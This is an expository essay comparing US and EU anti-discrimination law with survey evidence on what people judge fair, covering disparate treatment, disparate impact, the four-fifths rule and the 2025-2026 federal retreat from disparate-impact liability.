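# Normative and Descriptive Standards of Fairness: Where Anti-Discrimination Law and Public Judgements of Fairness Diverge

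## What fairness requires and what people think is fair

Fairness is a standard for judging how one party treats another. People apply it to prices, wages, rents, hiring and lending, and increasingly to decisions that software makes or helps to make. A person who calls a practice unfair may mean that it violates some rule or principle, or that people generally object to it. Anti-discrimination law, which bars treating people worse because of traits such as race or sex, can forbid a practice that hardly anyone objects to, and surveys can find that nearly everyone objects to a practice that no such law covers.

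Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, asked 107 residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone about a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for $15 and raised the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Eighty-two percent called the increase unfair.

Kuhn and Osaki (2023), in *When is Discrimination Unfair?*, surveyed 642 Americans recruited online. The survey included the case of an employer choosing between two equally qualified applicants, one black and one white, for a job dealing with customers. He has no objection to working with black colleagues, but many of his customers have told him they would rather not deal with a black employee. He hires the white applicant to avoid losing sales.

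Each case raises three questions. Is it lawful? Is it morally right? Do most people judge it fair?

Anti-discrimination law does not cover the shovel price, because every customer pays $20, whatever their race, sex or religion. Many US states regulate prices in a declared emergency through separate statutes against price gouging. Whether the store acted wrongly is harder to say. A defender can argue that at $15 the shovels go to whoever arrives first, while at $20 a few remain for people who need one badly enough to pay. A critic can answer that someone may badly need a shovel and not have $20 to spend, and that the store did nothing to earn the extra $5. The 82 percent figure shows what most people think, but it does not settle this argument.

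The employer, by contrast, breaks US law. Race is a protected characteristic, meaning a trait on which the law restricts differential treatment, and turning someone away because of it is direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment. Under guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces the federal employment statutes, it is no defence that the employer was following his customers' preferences rather than his own. The guidance is reproduced in FEDweek, a publication for US federal employees. HR Dive reported a similar case, in which the EEOC sued a home-care provider in Flint, Michigan, alleging that over two months one black nursing assistant received five assignments to a particular area while three white colleagues received more than 135.

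Most moral theories would also condemn the employer, since he denies the applicant a job because of other people's prejudice. Yet Kuhn and Osaki's respondents did not, on average, rate his decision as unfair. That average combines versions with a black applicant and versions with a white applicant, and respondents judged discrimination more harshly when the person who lost the job was black. Even so, the average judgement was much milder than in the shovel case.

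### Normative and descriptive standards

A normative standard is a rule or principle about how people ought to be treated, whether or not anyone agrees with it, such as "Employers must not reject applicants because of race". Utilitarianism, the Ten Commandments, professional codes of ethics and the Fair Housing Act are all normative standards. A descriptive standard is a generalisation about what people judge to be fair, such as "Most Canadians in a 1980s survey objected to raising prices after a storm". Someone can accept that this is true and still think the majority was mistaken.

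Researchers who study automated decisions make the same distinction. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) observed that most earlier work on fair algorithms was normative, meaning that it began by prescribing how decisions ought to be made and assumed that society already agreed on what fairness is. They instead studied what people perceive as fair.

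Kahneman and his co-authors called their approach "purely descriptive" and claimed no normative status for their "rules of fairness". They used "it is fair" as short for "a substantial majority of the population studied thinks it fair". Their later statement that it is unfair for a firm to exploit unemployment by cutting wages therefore describes what most respondents thought, though it is easy to read as criticism of the firm. Respondents chose among "completely fair", "acceptable", "unfair" and "very unfair", and the researchers combined the first two answers, so a practice that counts as fair in their results may be one that people found only acceptable.

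Kahneman and colleagues' explanation of these judgements is another reason to distinguish descriptive from normative standards of fairness. They argue that people judge new terms against a reference transaction, the earlier or customary price, wage or rent. This reference serves as a basis for judgement because it is normal, "not necessarily because it is just". Terms that people at first resent can in time become the reference. On this account, a pay scale that had always paid women less could serve as the reference, and a complaint about the scale itself would need some other standard.

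Legal and popular standards of fairness can diverge partly because the idea they share leaves much open. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter on fairness in the governance of AI, describes fairness as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people may agree on it in the abstract and still disagree about what it requires. The chapter cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who divided justice into a constant precept, "treat like cases alike", and a varying criterion for deciding which cases are alike. Anti-discrimination law supplies one such criterion, under which two applicants who differ only in race are alike. The shovel respondents used another, under which a customer today is like a customer yesterday and should pay the same. Neither criterion follows from the precept, and conduct that is unfair under one may be fair under the other.

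### Law, morality and social norms

Law is only one normative standard, and it can be morally mistaken. The US Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968 but did not extend its protection to families with children until it amended the Act in 1988, with effect from 1989. A landlord who put all families with young children in one building therefore did not violate the Act in 1985 but generally did by 1990, although nothing about the families or the buildings had changed. If the practice wronged those families in 1990, it very probably wronged them in 1985 too, and the earlier law was mistaken in allowing it. If it wronged nobody, the later law forbids something harmless. Someone who believes that citizens owe obedience to any reasonable statute could reply that the amendment itself made the practice wrong, but that would be a wrong of disobedience, and it would leave open whether the families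 had a complaint of their own.

Whether a practice is lawful also depends on the place and date. By 2001, Massachusetts law protected tenants who received public assistance, a group that the federal Act does not list. One can answer the legal question by looking up the rule, without endorsing it.

A survey result cannot establish an obligation by itself either. Getting from "82 percent think the store acted unfairly" to "the store ought not to have done it" requires a moral premise about why the opinion of the 82 percent should bind the store, and no survey contains that premise. Legal philosophers who use surveys mostly accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025), an entry on this type of research, reports that much of the field thinks a match between legal and ordinary concepts gives the law at most a defeasible reason (one that other considerations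 can outweigh) to adopt the ordinary concept. Many of these scholars reject the lay view. Some argue that the ordinary notion of intent reflects a bias that the law should try to eliminate.

A social norm is a pattern of conduct that members of a group expect of one another and enforce through disapproval or by taking their business elsewhere, rather than through courts. Kahneman and colleagues asked people whether they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while its competitor was temporarily closed, and 68 percent said they would. In a separate sample, 69 percent said they would switch if the nearer store discriminated against its older workers. The questions were hypothetical, and people may not act as they said they would. But respondents were about equally willing to say they would switch in the two cases, although anti-discrimination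 law covers only the treatment of the older workers.

### Judgements, beliefs about others and expectations

Surveys can ask people whether they consider an act fair or whether they think others would consider it fair. The second question measures a belief about public opinion, which may be wrong. Kuhn and Osaki deliberately asked for people's own judgements. They point out that in a country as politically polarised as the United States, the two answers could differ widely, and that the answer about others would depend heavily on which others the respondent had in mind. An earlier experiment by Barr, Lane and Nosenzo asked British university students which discriminatory acts other people regard as fair, so its results cannot be compared directly with those of a survey of people's own judgements.

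Expectations about what firms will do are a further matter. Kahneman and colleagues described a gardener, Mr Green, who pays two workers $7 an hour and learns that others, equally competent, would do the work for $6. They asked some respondents what it would be fair for him to do and others what he would probably do:

| Mr Green's business | Say it is fair to replace the workers or bargain their pay down | Expect him to try to cut his labour costs |
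|---|---|---|
| Doing poorly | 67% | 75% |
| Doing well | 25% | 49% |

The authors concluded that the gap between what people consider fair and what they expect tends to be rather small, in part because people adapt their views of fairness to how firms behave. The figures support this much better for the struggling business than for the thriving one, where about twice as many people expected the cut as approved of it. In the same survey, 60 percent expected a garage mechanic to replace an expensive part on a regular customer's car when a cheap repair would have done, but that does not mean they approved.

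People's beliefs about what the law allows can differ from their judgements of what it should allow, so a survey needs to ask about each separately. Abravanel and Cunningham (2002), in *How Much Do We Know?*, surveyed 1,001 American adults for the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. For each of ten situations, they asked whether the owner, agent or lender should be able to act that way "regardless of what the law says", and whether it is legal under federal law. Eighteen percent knew that it is illegal to advertise a flat with the words "Christians preferred" but thought that the owner should be able to do it anyway. Forty-two percent wrongly believed that federal law forbids a landlord to turn down an applicant for being a bad housekeeper.

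### Four combinations

A practice can be legal or illegal, and survey respondents can judge it fair or unfair. The table below gives real examples of all four combinations. The pricing examples come from Kahneman and colleagues, and the housing examples come from Abravanel and Cunningham.

| | Most people judge it fair | Most people judge it unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful** | A grocer whose wholesale cost for lettuce has gone up by 30 cents a head raises the price by 30 cents (79% acceptable) | A hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm (82% unfair) |
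| **Unlawful** | A landlord lets families with young children rent in only one of his buildings, because children are noisy (59% say he should be able to) | A white family selling through an estate agent will accept only white buyers (80% say they should not be able to) |

"Lawful" here means only that anti-discrimination law does not forbid the practice, and "unlawful" refers to US federal law. The columns are approximate. The housing survey asked what people should be able to do and never used the word "fair". A respondent may well think that a landlord has the right to run his buildings unfairly, so the 59 percent may overstate how many would call the arrangement fair.

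The employer who defers to his customers belongs in the bottom row, but it is hard to say in which column. Kuhn and Osaki report an average rating close to the middle of the scale, which could mean that most people are neutral or that they are split between finding the decision very fair and very unfair. Sometimes there is no clear majority view. Grgić-Hlača and her colleagues surveyed 576 people about the information that a computer program uses to help judges decide on bail, and for some of the items they found no clear consensus on whether using them was fair.

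A majority, where one exists, shows only how one population answered one question. Wording alone can change whether a majority opposes a practice. Abravanel (2006), in *Do We Know More Now?*, repeated the housing survey in 2005 and found 42 percent opposed to the landlord who keeps families with children in one building, still a minority. In a new version, the landlord has an empty flat in a building he now keeps free of children but tells a family that he has nothing to rent. Sixty-one percent opposed that. Federal law forbids both, but respondents seem to have cared that the second landlord also turns the family away and misleads them.

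*Profit vs Morality* (2020), a survey experiment on hiring, found that telling respondents that discrimination is morally wrong sharply reduced their acceptance of profitable discrimination. Only a "significant minority" found discrimination acceptable when refusing to discriminate would reduce the firm's profit, a lower level of acceptance than Kuhn and Osaki's average suggests. The two studies used different respondents and questions, and either difference could explain the contrast.

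Judgements of fairness also differ between groups. In 2005, 42 percent of the general public opposed the one-building rule for families, compared with a majority (52 percent) of African Americans. There is less evidence about differences between places. The two housing surveys found no reliable differences in support for the law between regions of the United States. Kahneman and colleagues thought their broad conclusion would probably hold outside urban Canada, but the detailed rules might vary.

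The largest shift on record here was in white Americans' views on housing discrimination. Between 1972 and 1982, 60 percent of white Americans said they would vote for a law that let homeowners refuse to sell to black buyers. By 1996 the figure was 29 percent. The Fair Housing Act had prohibited racial discrimination in most home sales since 1968, so white opinion moved toward a legal rule that had not changed.

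## What anti-discrimination law prohibits

Anti-discrimination law in the United States and the European Union does not cover all unfair treatment, only certain treatment, on certain grounds, in certain parts of life, mainly work, housing, credit and services. The US Fair Housing Act, for example, bans turning away buyers because they are black. An employer who rejects everyone born under Scorpio is being arbitrary, but neither system lists star signs as a protected characteristic, so the applicants would have no claim on that ground. They would need to show that the rule disadvantaged them as members of a protected group, such as women or Muslims, compared with other people in a similar position, and even then the employer might have a defence.

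### Characteristics and domains

Congress passed American anti-discrimination law one statute at a time. The EU works mainly through directives, which require member states to pass matching national laws. The table lists the main characteristics that each system protects in each domain.

| Domain | US federal law | EU directives |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964); age from 40; disability | Sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation |
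| Housing | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, disability, having children in the household (Fair Housing Act) | Racial or ethnic origin, sex |
| Credit | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | Racial or ethnic origin, sex |
| Hotels, restaurants and similar services | Race, colour, religion, national origin, disability | Racial or ethnic origin, sex |
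| Bodies receiving federal money | Race, colour, national origin (Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964); sex, in education; disability | No direct counterpart |

American anti-discrimination law covers education, jobs, housing, credit and public accommodation. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains that the law covers these domains because they shape people's lives and because dominant groups had historically used them deliberately to keep others down.

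Courts cannot add a characteristic to these lists, but they can interpret an existing one broadly. In 2020 the US Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that firing someone for being gay is sex discrimination, since an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not have fired a woman for the same reason. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list, introduced by the words "such as", but the Court of Justice has declined to use it to add characteristics to those in the directives. It ruled in 2014 that obesity is not a protected characteristic in itself, although it can amount to a disability.

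The same conduct can therefore be unlawful in one domain and not in another. A restaurant that refuses to serve men does not violate the federal public accommodations statute, which does not cover sex discrimination, though many state laws forbid this. A hotel that refuses a gay couple does not breach any EU directive, though it breaks national law in most member states. Some laws also exempt small employers or landlords. Title VII covers only employers with at least 15 workers, and the Fair Housing Act exempts many landlords who live in a building with no more than four homes. An 1866 statute still prohibits those landlords from refusing tenants because of race.

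An anti-discrimination statute can cover a wide range of practices within its domain. The Fair Housing Act covers advertising as well as sales and rentals, including the choice of actors in an advertisement and the areas where it appears. In June 2022 the Justice Department announced a settlement with Meta over software that chose which Facebook users saw housing advertisements. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025), Meta agreed to stop using characteristics such as race and gender to target these advertisements, and paid $115,054, the highest civil penalty the Act allowed.

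### A claim of direct discrimination

The EU directives define direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable ...". The words "would be" allow a claimant to use a hypothetical person for the comparison when there is no real one. Under US statutes, the test is whether the employer, landlord or lender acted "because of" a protected characteristic. This usually means asking what would have happened if the person's race or sex had been different.

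A woman with a letter from an employer that reads "we do not employ women" needs little other evidence of discrimination. Most plaintiffs have no such direct evidence, so in 1973 the Supreme Court set out a series of steps for proving discrimination without it. Suppose a firm rejects Ms Hall, a black bookkeeper.

1. Ms Hall shows that she was qualified, that the firm turned her down, and that the job stayed open or went to someone of another race.
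2. The firm offers a lawful reason, for example that the successful applicant had more experience. At this point it has to produce some evidence for the reason, but it does not have to prove that the reason was the real one.
3. Ms Hall has to prove that the reason is a pretext for discrimination. She might show that the successful applicant had less experience than she did, or that the firm had never cared about experience before.

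Under US law, the burden of persuading the court stays with Ms Hall throughout. EU law requires the employer to prove that there was no discrimination once the claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume it. A European claimant who has established those facts therefore wins if the evidence is evenly balanced at the end, whereas Ms Hall would lose.

An employer can discriminate intentionally without being hostile. Johnson Controls, a battery manufacturer, kept fertile women out of jobs involving lead because lead can harm a fetus. The company's concern may have been sincere, but in 1991 the Supreme Court held that the policy was direct discrimination because it set one rule for women and another for men.

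A decision-maker can discriminate directly without naming the protected characteristic. A landlord who rejects applicants from certain postcodes to keep out black tenants is discriminating directly. He is using postcode as a proxy, which is permitted data that correlates with a protected characteristic. If he uses postcodes for some other reason and happens to exclude mostly black applicants, any claim against him would be for indirect discrimination.

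Laws against race and sex discrimination protect everyone, including members of the majority. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for Ohio's youth-corrections agency, alleged that it passed her over for promotion in favour of a lesbian colleague and later gave her post to a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer who discriminates against the majority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that extra requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) summarises the holding as requiring the same evidentiary standard for all plaintiffs in disparate-treatment cases. The Court did not decide whether Ohio had discriminated against Ames.

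The rules for age and disability are different. A 45-year-old can complain that an employer favoured a 30-year-old, but federal law gives the 30-year-old no claim if the employer favours the 45-year-old. A person without a disability also cannot complain that an employer made allowances for a colleague who has one. Disability law requires employers to make reasonable allowances.

### Customer preference, group averages and other defences

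Title VII lets employers select by religion, sex or national origin when the trait is a "bona fide occupational qualification", meaning the job cannot be done otherwise. Congress left race out of that exception, so the employer in Kuhn and Osaki's survey cannot rely on it.

A federal appeals court applied the rule in 2010 to an Indiana nursing home that kept black nursing assistants away from residents who had asked for white ones. The home argued that it was respecting its residents' rights. The court answered that residents could choose carers they hired privately, but that the home could not assign its staff by race to satisfy them.

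If customers' wishes were a defence, the law would fail to protect black applicants where prejudice is most common, which is where they most need protection. A business owner can object that he will lose sales because of prejudice he did not create. That loss is real when he alone refuses to discriminate, but it shrinks when the same prohibition binds his competitors, because they cannot lawfully turn away black applicants to attract customers who want an all-white staff.

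Customers' wishes carry a little more weight where the characteristic is sex or religion. American courts have allowed employers to consider sex when staffing intimate care, for privacy reasons, but in 1971 an appeals court ruled that passengers' preference for female flight attendants did not entitle Pan American World Airways to hire only women for the job. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a client's objection to an engineer's Islamic headscarf did not make working without it a requirement of her job. But it has also held that an employer may ban all visible religious symbols if it genuinely needs to appear neutral, and in 2021 it accepted that customers' legitimate wishes can help show that need.

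Customers can also affect who works even when no employer states a preference. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* gives the example of ride-hailing companies, which have dismissed drivers because of low passenger ratings. Some of those ratings may reflect racial prejudice, but the companies have escaped liability under Title VII, which protects employees but not independent contractors.

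Economists call worse treatment that stems from dislike of a group taste-based discrimination, and treating an individual according to what one believes is true of the group on average statistical discrimination. Having no prejudice and being right about the average is generally no defence. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to pay almost 15 percent more than men into their pension fund, because women on average live longer and so draw a pension for more years. Nobody disputed the mortality tables, but the Supreme Court held in 1978 that the department had violated Title VII. The statute protects individuals, and many women die younger than the average man, so they had paid more without drawing a pension for longer.

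Anti-discrimination law forbids generalising about people from a short list of characteristics that they mostly cannot change, or should not have to, and that others have long used against them. It does not forbid generalising as such. Every employer relies on averages. A firm that requires a degree, for example, knows that some people without one would do the job well.

Legislatures have nevertheless allowed some generalisations. US credit rules let lenders include age in a statistically sound scoring system, as long as applicants aged 62 or over are not marked down for their age. EU law lets employers treat people differently by age if they have a legitimate aim and use proportionate means, but it does not allow this justification for direct race discrimination. In 2010 the Court of Justice allowed the German state of Hesse to set a maximum age of 30 for recruiting firefighters, relying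 on medical evidence about how physical capacity declines with age. Insurers may also set prices by sex in much of the United States, but no longer in the EU.

### A claim of indirect discrimination

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company employed black workers at one of its North Carolina plants only in the labouring department, where the best-paid workers earned less than the worst-paid workers in the plant's other departments. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began to require passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. It also required a high-school diploma, which 34 percent of white men and 12 percent of black men in the state had. White employees hired earlier without diplomas were doing those jobs satisfactorily.

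In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbids such requirements unless they relate to the work, whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote this doctrine of disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A claim now proceeds as follows:

1. The plaintiff identifies a particular practice, such as a test, and shows that it causes a substantial disadvantage to a protected group.
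2. The employer has to prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Here the burden of proof, and not merely of producing evidence, is the employer's.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer's purpose with less disadvantage and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

In 1977, the Supreme Court ruled against Alabama's requirement that prison guards be at least five feet two inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. The rule did not mention sex, but it excluded about 41 percent of women and less than 1 percent of men. The state argued that guards need to be strong, and the Court replied that the state could test applicants for strength. In the same case, the Court upheld a rule that explicitly barred women from certain guard posts in Alabama's violent maximum-security prisons for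 men.

Under the EU test, courts ask whether an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If so, the defendant has to show a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. European courts also weigh the harm against the aim. A Bulgarian electricity company placed meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, too high for anyone to read, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. It said this was to prevent tampering. In 2015 the Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court to consider whether other methods would work and, even if none would, whether the insult and inconvenience to a whole district were disproportionate to the aim.

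American law treats indirect discrimination as the less serious wrong. A plaintiff who proves it under Title VII can recover lost pay and have the practice stopped, but cannot get the damages for distress or the punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. If a practice disadvantages older workers, the employer need only show that it was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

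*Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* describes two reasons for the doctrine. One is to catch well-hidden intentional discrimination, which the timing of Duke Power's tests suggests. The other is to prevent earlier injustice from carrying forward, since black workers' lower scores partly reflected the segregated schools they had attended. An employer who plainly had no intent to discriminate should escape liability if the first were the only reason, but the employer's intent is irrelevant under the second.

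### The four-fifths rule

The EEOC and other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines' rough test, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 42 of 100 from group B. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42, so the ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. This is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80, so the result counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the employer had selected 48 people from group B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80. The rule does not require equal selection rates, a condition known as demographic parity, which would give a ratio of 1.

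These figures are unlikely to be due to luck. If both groups had the same underlying chance of selection, a gap of 18 percentage points or more would appear only about 1 percent of the time. But the ratio alone doesn't show this, because it ignores the number of applicants. An employer who selects 6 of 10 people from one group and 4 of 10 from another has a ratio of 0.67, and luck often produces a gap of that size. An employer who selects 6,000 of 10,000 and 5,000 of 10,000 has a ratio of 0.83 and passes, although luck would almost never produce that gap. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that audits of software that rely on fixed thresholds raise false alarms in small groups and miss disparities in large ones. The Guidelines allow for both problems, and courts usually look at statistical significance as well.

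A low ratio does not show what caused the difference, either. The employer in the example might be filling two kinds of job:

| | Group A: selected of applicants | Group B: selected of applicants | Selection rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 45 of 50 | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Office jobs | 15 of 50 | 24 of 80 | 30% |
| Total | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | |

Within each kind of job, the two groups do equally well. The ratio of 0.70 arises only because more of group B applied for office jobs, which are harder to get. If the employer steered them there, the steering is the practice to challenge, but there may be no case if they chose freely. Where a test does cause the difference, the employer can still defend the test as job related.

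An employer that passes the four-fifths test can still be liable for discrimination. In a Connecticut case from 1982, 54 percent of black candidates passed a written examination for promotion, against 80 percent of white candidates. The state then promoted a larger share of its black candidates than of its white ones, but the Supreme Court held that this was no defence against claims by the black candidates who had lost their chance of promotion by failing the examination. Chien and colleagues note that the EEOC calls the four-fifths figure "merely a rule of thumb", and that research on machine learning has given it far more weight than the law does.

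### Two purposes that can conflict

Lawyers disagree about the purpose of these rules. Some take the anti-classification view that discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by race, sex or another protected characteristic, whoever benefits. Others take the anti-subordination view that it is wrong because it keeps a group in an inferior position, and that the law may have to take account of the characteristic to end this.

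The anti-classification and anti-subordination views lead to the same conclusion in most of the cases above. The nursing home's conduct is objectionable on the first view because it sorted staff by race, and on the second because it subjected only black workers to a humiliation. The two views lead to different conclusions about affirmative measures, which favour members of a disadvantaged group. On the anti-classification view, a hiring preference for black applicants is the same kind of act as a preference for white ones. People who hold the anti-subordination view see a difference between excluding a group and including it, though they may still reject a particular measure as ineffective or too burdensome for others.

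Disparate-impact liability is hard to reconcile with the anti-classification view, because an employer who wants to avoid it has to count people by race and may be tempted to adjust the results. In 2003 New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams, and no black candidate scored high enough to be eligible for the vacant posts. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that the city had acted because of race without the required strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable. The dissenters stressed the long exclusion of black firefighters from senior ranks and thought the city had good reason to doubt its exams.

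American employers may still adopt some affirmative measures. Under two Supreme Court decisions, from 1979 and 1987, a measure must respond to a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated type of job, be temporary and narrowly tailored, and not unnecessarily harm other employees' interests, according to *What's New at the EEOC*, a bulletin from the employers' association ASE. On 29 June 2026 the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action plans, with effect from 6 July. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) says that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith. The two court decisions still stand, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes, but an employer who relies on them now takes a greater risk.

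EU law also allows "positive action" within limits. In 1997 the Court of Justice accepted a German rule that gave women priority for promotion over equally qualified men at levels where women were under-represented, provided that the employer could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. Three years later it rejected a Swedish rule that allowed universities to appoint a less qualified candidate from the under-represented sex.

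### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order rests on the anti-classification view. Its stated principle is "equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes", and its stated objection to the doctrine is that it pushes businesses into racial balancing. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order required all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant regulations under Title VI, which covers bodies that receive federal money.

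The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025. It relied partly on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court treated it as settled that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. The department argued that regulations cannot forbid what the statute permits. It added that disparate impact rules require recipients of federal money to study their results by race to find out whether they are at risk, and that recipients may then use race to change those results. The Department of Transportation adopted a matching rule in June 2026, and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The health department has also issued a final rule, which KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) examines.

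These Title VI changes have a large practical effect because the Court also held in *Sandoval* that private people cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations, which left the agencies as the only enforcers. A parent whose child's school disciplines black pupils more often under a neutral rule can still sue under Title VI for intentional discrimination. The parent could previously complain to the Education Department about an unintended effect, but the department no longer treats such effects as discrimination.

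In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amended the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The amendment took effect on 21 July 2026. It removes the "effects test", states that the Act does not recognise disparate impact, and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, a form of affirmative measure. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the Bureau received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Borrowers can still sue lenders under the Act itself. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Act covers disparate impact, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading.

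The executive has a harder time changing the rules for employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the Courthouse News Service article *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office read the statute as covering only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and it would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are job related. This reading treats the doctrine as a way to detect hidden intent and drops the concern with past injustice. It is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the Court looked beyond the employer's intentions, or with the 1991 amendment, which makes the employer prove business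 necessity. The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts do not have to follow it.

The Office of Personnel Management has since removed the Guidelines from the rules on federal hiring (OPM, 2026). The EEOC plans to withdraw them too. Its regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027 (National Law Review, 2026), and the proposal went to the White House for review in October. The EEOC's Guidelines, including the four-fifths test, remain in place until it publishes a final rule. Withdrawing them would remove this rule of thumb, but the claim would still be available under the statute.

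Other decisions affect evidence and enforcement. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers give the race and sex of their workers by type of job. Employers have filed these reports since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The reports lack the applicant numbers needed for a four-fifths calculation, but they can show where a workforce looks unusual enough to investigate. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In late October the EEOC revoked its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*).

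### What remains in force

Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and tenants and buyers can bring them under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 2015 to cover unintended effects. Under that ruling, plaintiffs must prove, among other things, that the defendant's policy caused the disparity. Only Congress or the Court can remove these claims. Direct discrimination remains unlawful wherever it was before, and *Ames* has made it easier for some plaintiffs to prove.

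State law adds protection. In September 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance reported that fourteen state attorneys general had issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and health care (NFHA, 2026). California's employment and housing statutes recognise disparate impact independently of federal law. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. In Massachusetts, rental applicants sued SafeRent Solutions under federal and state law, alleging that its tenant-screening scores disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers, and SafeRent settled.

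The federal government may challenge some of these laws. Executive Order 14281 also told the Attorney General to consider whether federal authority overrides state rules on disparate impact (National Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, 2025). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so any challenge would have to succeed in court.

The EU has kept its rules on indirect discrimination, which also cover decisions made with software, but it has postponed part of its AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. For "high-risk" uses, which include recruitment and credit scoring, the Act requires providers to manage risks, check their data for possible bias and make human oversight possible. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027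 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). A job applicant in Germany or France can already sue over a discriminatory screening program, but the Act does not yet require the program's maker to check for bias in advance.

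## Fairness as a judgement about change

A woman who sues over unequal pay compares her wage with a man's. When Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked Canadians whether wage cuts, rent increases and higher shovel prices were fair, most of the answers were consistent with a different comparison, between the terms a worker, tenant or customer used to have and the terms they have now.

### The surveys in Toronto and Vancouver

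Kahneman and colleagues surveyed randomly selected adults in the two metropolitan areas by telephone between May 1984 and July 1985. Each call lasted about ten minutes and included at most five questions on fairness. Many questions came in pairs that differed in one detail. No respondent heard both versions, so nobody could adjust a second answer to match the first.

One pair of scenarios concerned a photocopying shop whose only employee earns $9 an hour. Business is satisfactory, but a nearby factory has closed, and other small shops now hire reliable workers for similar jobs at $7. In one version the owner cuts the employee's pay to $7, which 83 percent of respondents called unfair. In the other the employee leaves and the owner pays a replacement $7, which only 27 percent called unfair. The job pays $7 in both versions, but only the first worker had been earning $9.

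| Situation | Version more people judged unfair | Version fewer people judged unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at the photocopying shop falls from $9 to $7 | For the current employee (83%) | For a replacement (27%) |
| Unemployment is high and pay buys less than last year | 7% wage cut, no inflation (62%) | 5% raise, 12% inflation (22%) |
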